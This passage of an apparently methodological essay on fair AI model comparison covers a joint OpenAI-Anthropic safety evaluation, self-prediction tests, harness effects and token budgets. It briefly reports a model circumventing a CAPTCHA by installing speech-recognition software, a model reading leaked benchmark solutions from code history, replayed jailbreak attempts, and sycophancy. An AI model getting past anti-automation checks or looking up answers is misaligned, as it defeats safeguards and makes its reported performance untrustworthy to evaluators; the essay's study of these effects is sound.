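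Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measures overconfidence and discrimination separately. Every model tested was overconfident about its chances of success, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with MMLU scores, and questions whether the dataset measures situational awareness in particular.

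### The exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers build many tests while working on their own models, and those tests may suit other models poorly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models and on their own. Both companies relaxed some external safety filters for these tests and warned readers not to treat the results as precise comparisons.

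OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it knew its own models better and had more access to them. It left out its tests of developer messages, a level of instruction between the system's and the user's, because OpenAI and Anthropic structure these messages differently. One remaining test used conversations in which human testers had tried to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. OpenAI replayed these conversations to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which did slightly better than OpenAI's o3.

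That result is weak evidence about which developer's models are harder to manipulate. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers had searched for weaknesses in its models but not in Claude. A fairer test would give the same testers equal time with each model, even though they would write different attacks for each.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, couldn't test o3-pro because it needed an interface that Anthropic's test software didn't support well. They also had to leave out any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. In their largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 held long simulated conversations with each model, and Claude Opus 4 then scored the behaviour. Because the conversations started from 250 fairly arbitrary prompts, they call the absolute scores "not meaningful", but they think clear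 differences between models usually reflect noticeable differences in behaviour.

This is a sensible limit on what to conclude, but even the differences need some caution, because Claude Opus 4 scored itself as well as the other models, usually without being shown which was which.

The companies also tested Claude with different settings. OpenAI usually turned Claude's reasoning on, while Anthropic turned it off for the simulated conversations. This difference could affect the results, since Claude did better with reasoning off in one of OpenAI's jailbreaking tests. A table combining the two reports would mix results from two configurations of Claude.

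The exercise was still useful, because finding a problem in a model doesn't require a score comparable with another model's. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests covered situations its own did not, such as whistleblowing, and that they confirmed some weaknesses it was already working on. OpenAI also concluded that more standardised test software would make future exercises easier.

### What a separate test for each model costs

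Some tests can't be run on certain models, whatever the budget. Concept injection requires access to activations, and the design in *Looking Inward* requires permission to fine-tune. The models that can be tested may be too few to establish whether a pattern holds generally, such as stronger models introspecting better.

Researchers have to adapt the test to each model that allows it. For concept injection, they have to extract new vectors and search for a suitable layer and strength. Lindsey mostly used a strength of 2, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used 4, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used 20. These strengths aren't directly comparable, because they multiply vectors extracted in different ways from different models.

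The scores from separately developed tests may also mean different things. Lindsey's 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 is the share of trials in which the model both noticed an injection and named it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' 39.9% for Qwen 32B is the probability of the word "yes" at a fixed point in the answer, after an injection earlier in the conversation. The two figures therefore don't show that Qwen is twice as good at introspection.

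Researchers may also test one model more thoroughly than others. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried all 24 prompts on Qwen 32B but ran only limited replications on two larger models. That was fine for finding out whether the effect exists, but Qwen would have had an unfair advantage if the models had been ranked by their best scores.

Much of the work has to be repeated when a new model comes out. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the joint exercise's testing period but before the reports appeared, so the published results did not include the company's newest model.

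Suppose a common test takes 200 hours to develop and 5 hours to run on each model, while a model-specific test takes 60 hours per model. Testing N models would then take 200 + 5N hours with the common test and 60N hours with model-specific tests.

| Number of models | Common test | Specific tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 hours | 60 hours |
| 3 | 215 hours | 180 hours |
| 4 | 220 hours | 240 hours |
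| 20 | 300 hours | 1,200 hours |

The two approaches take the same number of hours when 200 + 5N = 60N, or at about 3.6 models, so the common test takes less time from four models on. If developers then replaced all twenty models, retesting would take another 100 hours with the common test. With specific tests, it would take another 1,200 hours if none of the earlier work carried over, or 600 if half of it did.

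The time two tests take is worth comparing only if both can answer the question. A quick questionnaire can't show how one model detects an injection, so an evaluator who wants to know this has good reason to spend 60 hours on that model. Doing the same for twenty models would take 1,200 hours, which usually isn't justified. To rank all twenty, it is better to start with the common test. Specific tests can follow for the few models whose results are surprising or especially important.

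### One procedure with different material

An evaluator can sometimes avoid this choice by applying one procedure to material from each model to produce that model's questions or answer key. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) takes this approach. Each of its tasks uses the same prompt and answer format for every model, and a fixed method for finding the correct answer from the tested model's own behaviour.

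Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of behaviours. To test sycophancy, they measured how often each model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each subject in MMLU. They then asked the model to predict its own rates. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects, so each model is scored against its own behaviour, but all the scores are on one scale.

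The averages over all the behaviours were:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" after seeing the same questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves after seeing the same questions | +0.35 |

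A model predicted its own behaviour no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general, and other models' predictions about themselves fit its behaviour at least as well. Without these two comparisons (the last two rows), +0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were mostly drawing on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Newer and larger models were not detectably better at knowing what was particular to them.

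Scores like these are comparable only if every model gets the same controls, the same amount of material and the same scoring, and the evaluator searches for good settings in the same way for each. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts using six smaller models and one part of the data, then used those prompts unchanged for the frontier models and scored all the models on another part. This could have put the frontier models at a disadvantage, but Blandfort and Pawar found that tuning the prompts for each one would have added little.

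A comparable rule for concept injection would be to try the same number of layers at the same relative depths in every model. The layer chosen could still differ between models, but every model would need the same split of words and the same number of trials without an injection.

Measurement noise can make equal scores mean different things. Suppose a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of 0.9 for a model whose measured behaviour is consistent, but only 0.5 for one whose measured behaviour is noisy. A correlation of 0.3 would then be a third of the maximum for the first model and 60% of the maximum for the second. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this maximum for each model and behaviour, and leave out cases that are too noisy to be informative.

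Scores need a similar correction for guessing. As Binder and colleagues point out, if a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, it can predict itself with 80% accuracy by always saying "even". A model that writes even numbers half the time would get only 50% from the same strategy. The evaluator should therefore compare each model's accuracy with that of the best constant guess for that model.

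Even with a careful procedure, the tests will still differ somewhat in difficulty. For example, if each model's questions come from its developer's own behaviour guidelines, a model with a few vague rules will get an easier test than one with many demanding rules, so a higher score doesn't mean that the model behaves better.

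## Choosing the harness for agent tasks

An evaluator comparing Claude and GPT models on long tasks can run each in its developer's harness, Claude Code or Codex, or run both in a third one, and that choice may affect which model scores higher. The harness matters more for agent tasks than for short questions, because an agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each time the harness controls what the model sees, what it can do next and what happens if it has made a mistake.

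### Four ways to choose

A shared harness takes the least effort, but it may suit one model better than another. Running each model in its native harness is closer to how customers use it, but if one developer has put more work into its harness, any gain from that work counts toward its model's score.

A third option is to run every model in a small, fixed set of harnesses, as METR does. If the evaluator publishes every model's score in each harness, readers can see whether the models rank in the same order in all of them. Using several harnesses takes more runs, since five models in four harnesses make twenty combinations.

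The last option is to try several harnesses with each model and report the best result. This suits claims about what a model can do with strong elicitation, but it takes the most work.

### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in six harnesses

*Finding the Right Fit* has enough data to try all four options on one pair of models. It tests 66 configurations: five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, plus Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. The four shared harnesses are OpenHands, an open platform for models from many developers; DeepSeek Harness (DSH); PI, a minimal harness with four tools; and openJiuwen, a framework the experimenters used to build a coding agent. Every harness requested high reasoning effort and mostly kept its own default settings.

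These are the results on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5, tasks solved | GPT-6 Astra, tasks solved | Claude minus GPT, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands for both | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen for both | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DSH for both | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI for both | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |
| Native (Claude Code, Codex) | 31 | 35 | −6.3 |
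| Best found for each (OpenHands, PI) | 36 | 38 | −3.2 |
| Average over the four shared harnesses | 25.75 | 34 | −13.1 |

Some of the variation between harnesses is noise. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap in OpenHands is √(0.571 × 0.429 / 63 + 0.492 × 0.508 / 63), or 8.9 points. Claude's lead of 7.9 is therefore about 0.9 standard errors, which is weak evidence that Claude is better even in OpenHands. In PI the standard error is 8.5 points and GPT's lead is about 3.6 standard errors, which would be hard to get by chance. (Both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired calculation would be more exact.)

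The gap between the models changes by 38.1 points between OpenHands and PI, with a standard error of about 12. The change is about 3.1 standard errors, although picking the two most extreme of four harnesses exaggerates it a little. This is fairly clear evidence that the harness affects the gap, but it doesn't establish that the models' true order reverses, because Claude may not really be ahead in OpenHands.

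GPT leads by four tasks when each model uses its native harness and by two when each uses its best harness. Both leads are smaller than one standard error. The average over the four shared harnesses favours GPT more strongly, but it depends on which harnesses are included. Removing PI would reduce the average gap from 13.1 points to 7.4.

The "best found" row also overstates both models' scores, because the experimenters chose the best harness using the same tasks that produced the score. Suppose four harnesses are equally good for a model that solves half the tasks. On 63 tasks, each score has a standard error of 6.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the four scores would be about 6.5 points too high on average. The actual overstatement is smaller because all four harnesses share the same tasks, but it isn't zero. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the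 score on another avoids this problem.

A model's native harness didn't always give it the highest score. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on TUA-Bench, which covers general terminal use, and ALE-CLI, which covers professional workflows, but it came 7.9 points behind OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best harness for GPT, although it was at most 4.8 points behind. Across the four shared harnesses, the gap between Claude and GPT also varied much less on TUA-Bench (+4.2 to −7.2) and ALE-CLI (−0.7 to −8.2) than on Terminal-Bench 4.

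### Seven harnesses and ten models

*Harness-Bench* covers a larger grid of ten models and seven harnesses. In its main part, each model attempted 274 tasks once in each harness. The tasks include cleaning sales data and updating a set of records, and software checks the finished files and gives partial credit. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 39.2 points, with 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

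The interaction formula (the pairing's score minus the model's and the harness's averages, plus the overall average) distinguishes a bad pairing from a weak model or harness. For Qwen in Goose, it gives 25.9 − 52.8 − 62.5 + 65.0 = −24.4. Qwen is weaker than the average model and Goose slightly weaker than the average harness, but together they score 24 points less than expected from their averages. Each pairing ran only once, but noise of that size is very unlikely on 274 tasks.

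The top of the ranking was fairly stable, with GPT-5.6 Sol first in six of the seven harnesses, but the middle changed from one harness to another. Kimi K3 was ninth of ten in Claude Code and tied for third in OpenCode.

This grid is further evidence that a native harness is not always best. All three OpenAI models scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, but all three did better in Codex on a separate set of 26 tasks involving images and other media.

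*Harness-Bench* also guards against inflated scores by choosing a separate harness for each model on training tasks and then testing on other tasks. Compared with using one shared harness, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by at most 0.14 points. Much of the apparent benefit of matching harnesses to models may therefore disappear on new tasks.

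### How a harness turns an error into a failure

*Finding the Right Fit* examined 192 occasions when something went wrong in a sample of matched runs. The model itself started the response in 180 of them. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness had given the model usable information about the problem.

Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two harnesses on an image-editing task. It started the editor GIMP without a command to quit, so GIMP hung waiting for input. PI's shell has no default time limit, so the command never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, checked that the image was right and finished successfully after 11 minutes. The success was partly luck, because GIMP had already saved the image before it hung.

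Across two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in PI got stuck on a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI, which probably helps explain why this minimal harness suited it.

Malformed tool calls can have a similar effect. OpenHands stops a run when a model keeps repeating the same failing action. This happened in 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Almost all of those 48 runs scored zero. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Its low scores in OpenHands are a fair measure of how the two perform together but poor evidence of how well Kimi can program.

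Harnesses also differ in what they do when a response reaches its maximum length. PI ends the run, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue. It did so in 100 runs, 48 of which then scored above zero. Like PI, OpenCode doesn't continue a response that has hit the limit. Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that this ended 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts on one set of tasks, and all but one of those failed. When they raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a suggestive but not statistically significant increase.

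Training may explain some of the rest, because a model trained in one harness can do badly in another. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness's transcripts lost as much as 29 points in a different one. *Finding the Right Fit* cites Polar, a system for reinforcement learning inside existing harnesses. With Polar, the same Qwen model gained 0.6 points from training in its own Qwen Code harness and 22.6 points from training in Codex. A plausible explanation is that the model could already use Qwen Code well but had to learn Codex, in which case part of its low initial score in Codex came from lack of training in that harness.

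A harness can also raise a score through behaviour that the evaluator doesn't want. On one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated programs. In three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to complete the check. Two of them ended the run there with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically prompted it to continue, so the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and got full marks.

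### Studies that found smaller effects

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 36 long AI research tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a trained model. Each model had three attempts per task in Claude Code, in its native harness and in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first in every harness, GPT-5.5 second and Kimi K2.7 Code third.

The harness still had some effect on average scores, which run from 0 to 1. Switching from Claude Code to their native harnesses raised GPT's average by 0.019 and Kimi's by 0.055. Claude Code, the shared harness, was also Claude's native one, so it may have put the other two at a disadvantage. But Claude led GPT by 0.076, more than GPT gained from its native harness. Each model's best score from three attempts varied even less, by at most 0.035 between harnesses, so the harness mostly affected how consistently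 a model reached a good solution.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether models do better in their developers' own (native) harnesses than in a neutral one, deepagents. Two models attempted 80 private programming tasks twice in each harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in its native harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% and 54.4%, respectively. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the uncertainty is large. For Claude, the data are compatible with the native harness being anywhere from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better.

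Claude's average may hide a trade-off between task types. With its native harness, Claude scored 9 points lower on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test. The tasks also weren't a random sample, because the selection rule favoured those on which the two native systems had disagreed in an earlier trial.

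Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%, so Qwen was ahead in all three. Token use varied far more than the scores. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently, which may explain some of the difference.

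None of these studies can say much about small effects, because running the same model twice in the same harness also gives different results. Liu and Han therefore used repeated runs as a yardstick. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. Their main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. On the 45 hardest tasks, these were the median shares of tasks that changed from pass to fail or the reverse:

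| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Averaged over the seven models, no harness was better than another, but certain pairings of model and harness did show a real difference. On the larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, and the cut-off responses probably account for some of that. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

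Their scores also show which rankings stay the same when the harness changes. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first and Qwen3.6-35B last in all three harnesses. HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored closer together, and their order changed between harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4 solved 26 and 24 tasks in two runs, and DeepSeek solved 21 and 20. In OpenCode, HY4 solved 21 and 24, and DeepSeek solved 27 both times.

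### Why the studies disagree

The largest change that a different harness made to any one model's score varies widely between studies:

| Study | Tasks | Runs per pairing | Largest change, points | Did any models swap places? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding the Right Fit*, Terminal-Bench 4 | 63 | 1 | 27 | Yes |
| *Harness-Bench*, general tasks | 274 | 1 | 39 (next largest 9.5) | Yes |
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | 45 | 1 to 3 | 14 | Yes |
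| Vats and Golev | 50 | 1 | 8 | No |
| Li and colleagues, average score | 36 | 3 | about 5.5 | No |
| Arjmandi | 80 | 2 | 1.3 | No |

The three studies without a swap compared only two or three models, so there were fewer chances for one to occur.

How well a harness suits a model seems to depend a great deal on the kind of task. Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours per task, long enough for a command to hang or a conversation to outgrow its limit, while many SWE-bench Verified tasks need only a small change to existing code. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four harnesses with up to four models and applied the interaction formula to how often a run ended normally with something to score. The interaction for the same pairing could be positive on one benchmark and negative on another, so even a well-measured interaction may not carry over to other tasks.

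Stronger models are often less sensitive to the harness, but not always. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models when the task was to repair a reported bug, but it mainly helped the stronger ones on more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program, perhaps because the weaker models couldn't use the extra features. Claude Opus 5, also a strong model, still scored 27 points lower with PI than with OpenHands.

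A single run can make an effect look more certain than it is. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the scores with the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Anyone who had done only the second run would probably have reported a harness effect. With only 45 tasks, the same experiment would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time.

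Finally, a harness connects to a benchmark through code called an adapter, and a bad adapter can lower the harness's score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the experimenters raised OpenHands' response limit from 16,000 tokens to 128,000 because the default for their type of connection was so low. On two of the benchmarks, they also had openJiuwen show the model how much time was left, a feature they didn't add to the other harnesses. Both decisions are defensible, but they could have affected the scores.

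Liu and Han's study controls for noise best, and most of the harness effects they measured are small. Their tasks are mostly software repairs, though, so their results don't rule out the larger effects on Terminal-Bench 4. Changing the harness will probably move a strong model's score by a few points in most cases, with occasional large drops when a particular model and harness work badly together.

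### Do harnesses matter more than models?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that, on long tasks, the harness often affects performance more than the choice between comparable frontier models. It cites Epoch AI's finding that changing the harness can shift a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. It also cites a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder version, on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness.

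The paper's own experiment crosses three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks, with two runs of each pairing. These are the percentages solved:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But the experimenters picked three models close together on a coding leaderboard, and built harnesses that differed as much as possible. The minimal one had no retries, checking or way of shortening a long conversation, and the full one had all of these. These choices made a ratio above 1 likely. With a much weaker fourth model or three similar harnesses, the ratio could easily have been below 1.

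The paper also counts six reversals among the nine possible comparisons of two models across two harnesses. In each reversal, at least one of the two leads was 2.5 points or less. On 100 tasks, leads that small could easily be noise.

In *Harness-Bench*, whether scores vary much more between models than between harnesses depends on which models are included. Average scores span 17.9 points across the ten models and 7.2 points across the seven harnesses. Without Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the two small models that the experimenters ran locally, the ranges are 4.9 points for models and 4.3 for harnesses. Leaving out the weakest harness, Nanobot, as well reduces the range for harnesses to 1.4 points.

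Other results show more clearly that the model matters more than the harness. In Liu and Han's experiment, changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. They also cite the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, in which scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. *Harbor-Index* also found a much wider range across models than across harnesses.

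The claim that harnesses matter more is therefore true of some comparisons between nearly equal models, especially when one harness lacks basic features, but not of models in general. The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. If two models are 3 points apart, even a small harness effect can determine which scores higher, so readers need to know which harness the evaluator used.

### When one harness is enough

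Before choosing a harness, the evaluator should run each model on a few practice tasks in each candidate and check the transcripts for commands that never return, repeated malformed tool calls, responses that stop at the length limit and runs that end without a submission. It also helps to compare the share of runs that end normally, which Zhang and colleagues report separately from the share that succeed. If it is 98% for one model and 80% for another, the harness may be causing part of the gap. Adding a missing time limit for every model is usually better than reporting the resulting failures as a lack of ability.

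One harness is enough if the claim is only about that harness, as it is for a company that has already chosen one.

One harness can also be enough for a more general claim if the gap between the models is large. Apart from breakdowns, most of the studies found that a different harness changed a model's score by less than 10 points. If it raises one model's score by 10 points and lowers the other's by 10, the gap changes by 20. A different harness is therefore unlikely to reverse a lead of 25 points when the transcripts show no breakdowns, but it could reverse a lead of 5. This is only a rough guide, since the gap between Claude and GPT moved by 38 points on Terminal-Bench 4.

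For closer models, the evaluator should run at least two harnesses that differ in an important way, such as how they manage memory or handle errors. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends a minimum of two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment and stopping rules. Running each model twice in each harness shows whether changing the harness affects the scores more than a rerun does. That takes eight runs, compared with two if each model runs once in one harness. If money is short, comparing fewer models is probably better than skipping the reruns.

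When both developers offer a native harness, comparing the models in their native harnesses is a useful addition to testing them in shared ones. It can't replace the shared harnesses, because each native harness runs only one of the models, so an evaluator can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. An evaluator who wants to report the best harness for each model should try the same number of harnesses with every model, choose one for each using practice tasks, and then run the real test once.

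The evaluator should publish each harness's settings, every score and how much the scores varied between reruns, and say whether the models ranked in the same order in every harness. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, an evaluator who had run OpenHands and PI could report that GPT was clearly ahead in PI and that the OpenHands scores were too close to rank the two models. Averaging the two results would give GPT a lead of 11 points, which doesn't match its result in either harness.

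## Setting equal budgets and ruling out serving errors and chance

After choosing a harness, the evaluator must decide how much work each model may do before a run stops. Most evaluators want to give every model the same budget, but that could mean the same number of tokens, dollars, minutes, turns or attempts, or the same reasoning-effort setting. Budgets that are equal by one measure can be very unequal by another.

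### What an equal budget can mean

Suppose Model A costs $10 per million output tokens and writes 100 tokens a second, while Model B costs $2 per million and writes 50 tokens a second. Model B's tokenizer also needs 30% more tokens for the same text. The table shows how much text each model can write under three limits, measured in Model A's tokens:

| Limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 100,000 | 77,000 |
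| $1 | 100,000 | 385,000 |
| 10 minutes | 60,000 | 23,000 |

Model B can write about a quarter less than Model A under the token limit, almost four times as much under the money limit and less than half as much under the time limit.

A token limit also needs a rule about which tokens count. In an agent run, the harness sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step. Providers store (cache) the part they have already processed and charge less for it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) allows each agent 100 million tokens and counts cached input in full. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) allows 5 million, counting new input tokens in full, output tokens double and cached tokens at a tenth. A run with 4 million cached, 500,000 new and 200,000 output tokens counts as 4.7 million tokens under the first rule and 1.3 million under the second. Limiting only the visible answer would leave most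 of the cost uncontrolled when reasoning is switched on, since *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of such runs.

Money is often the most useful unit for a buyer, or for someone estimating what an attacker could afford. The evaluator has to measure actual costs, because list prices predict them poorly. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, cites a study of 336 comparisons between two models, in which the model with the lower list price cost more to run about a third of the time. In Moon's own test on 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.3 cents per problem and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents, so an equal budget would allow Terra nine attempts for each one by Fable.

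Turn limits are harder to equalise, because one model may run a single command per turn and another a long script. An evaluator who is given a turn or time limit can convert it to a token limit by checking how many tokens the models had used when they reached it. Using this method, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro amount to about 16 million tokens, and 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to about 7.3 million.

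The number of attempts also affects scores. McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models in one harness and let them submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the score by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't.

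They also compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The ten short attempts scored 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and the long one 42%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the average gain was only 3 points, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts. So how the budget is split into attempts can change which model scores higher. Counting any success also assumes that the user can tell which of the ten answers is right.

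### The same effort label on different models

Giving two models the same effort setting doesn't ensure equal budgets, because developers implement these settings in different ways. According to Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, gpt-oss learned to follow effort keywords in its prompt, Qwen3's reasoning stops when it reaches a limit, and Kimi K3 was penalised in training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes a number instead of a named level. Wei et al. (2026), in *Exstill*, cite results in which raising that number from 25 to 100 lifted the model's average on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

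Default effort levels also differ between developers. Moon found that GPT-5.6 models ran at medium effort when a request didn't specify a level, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 default to high effort, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Sun and colleagues measured how much higher effort raises cost on tasks that a model solves at every effort level. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest cost ratio between any model's highest and lowest setting was 42. Switching reasoning off can also raise the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much at "none" as at low, because it averaged 21.5 calls per agent task instead of 5.4 and reread the conversation at every call.

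Effort can change how a model gets its answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro files include a history of later changes to the code, which can contain the solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read the solution there on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Comparing models at different effort levels may therefore measure how often they look up the answer.

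*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) instead runs each developer's model at its own highest effort and reports token use as a result. That is reasonable for a claim about strong elicitation, but a model at its highest effort can run out of tokens before it answers. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning in a single call and reached its 64,000-token output limit before finishing the answer. The experimenters lowered it to medium effort, where it beat both competitors running at high effort. It is safer to test each model at two or three effort levels and plot the scores against token use.

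### Score as a curve over budget

A curve of score against budget shows whether a model has reached its limit or run out of tokens. One set of runs is enough to draw the whole curve. The harness records how many tokens the model had used when it first solved each task, and the score at a budget of t tokens is the share of runs that succeeded with t or fewer. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does the same with money instead of tokens in tests of security agents.

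The agents in that study didn't know their budget. This matters because an agent that can see its budget may submit early or take shortcuts when little is left. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* could check their remaining tokens at any time, so their runs with 5 million tokens don't show what they would have done with 1 million.

A curve drawn this way can never fall, because a task still counts as solved even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates were lower on most benchmarks.

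Larger token budgets can improve performance substantially. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* evaluates seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by 59% at most, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. This result doesn't show that one model is better than another or that a different harness would have helped.

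On other benchmarks, the effect varies widely. This table shows the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues found beyond the budgets that evaluators typically use. The last column, calculated from their figures, assumes that a score rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in budget:

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|
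| FrontierMath (12 tasks) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues nevertheless group it with SWE-Bench Pro as having little room for improvement. On HealthBench, one modest budget is probably enough.

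The budget also affects the gap between models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of short hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model and widened the gap between newer and older models. AISI has still used the lower limit to compare models, because without it the models solved too many of the tasks for the length to be measurable. That is a sensible reason for a low budget, as long as the result isn't taken as the most a model can do.

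### When two curves cross

Suppose Model A solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase. Model B starts at 30% and gains 20 points:

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% |
| 100 million | 60% | 70% |

The evaluator should report that A leads at budgets below 10 million tokens and B leads above that, and readers should look at the budgets that match their own use. Someone worried about a well-funded attacker should look at the largest budgets. Both curves need error bars, because the gap near the crossing is smaller than the noise and the true crossing could be some distance from 10 million tokens. AISI warns that its own curves could shift with larger samples.

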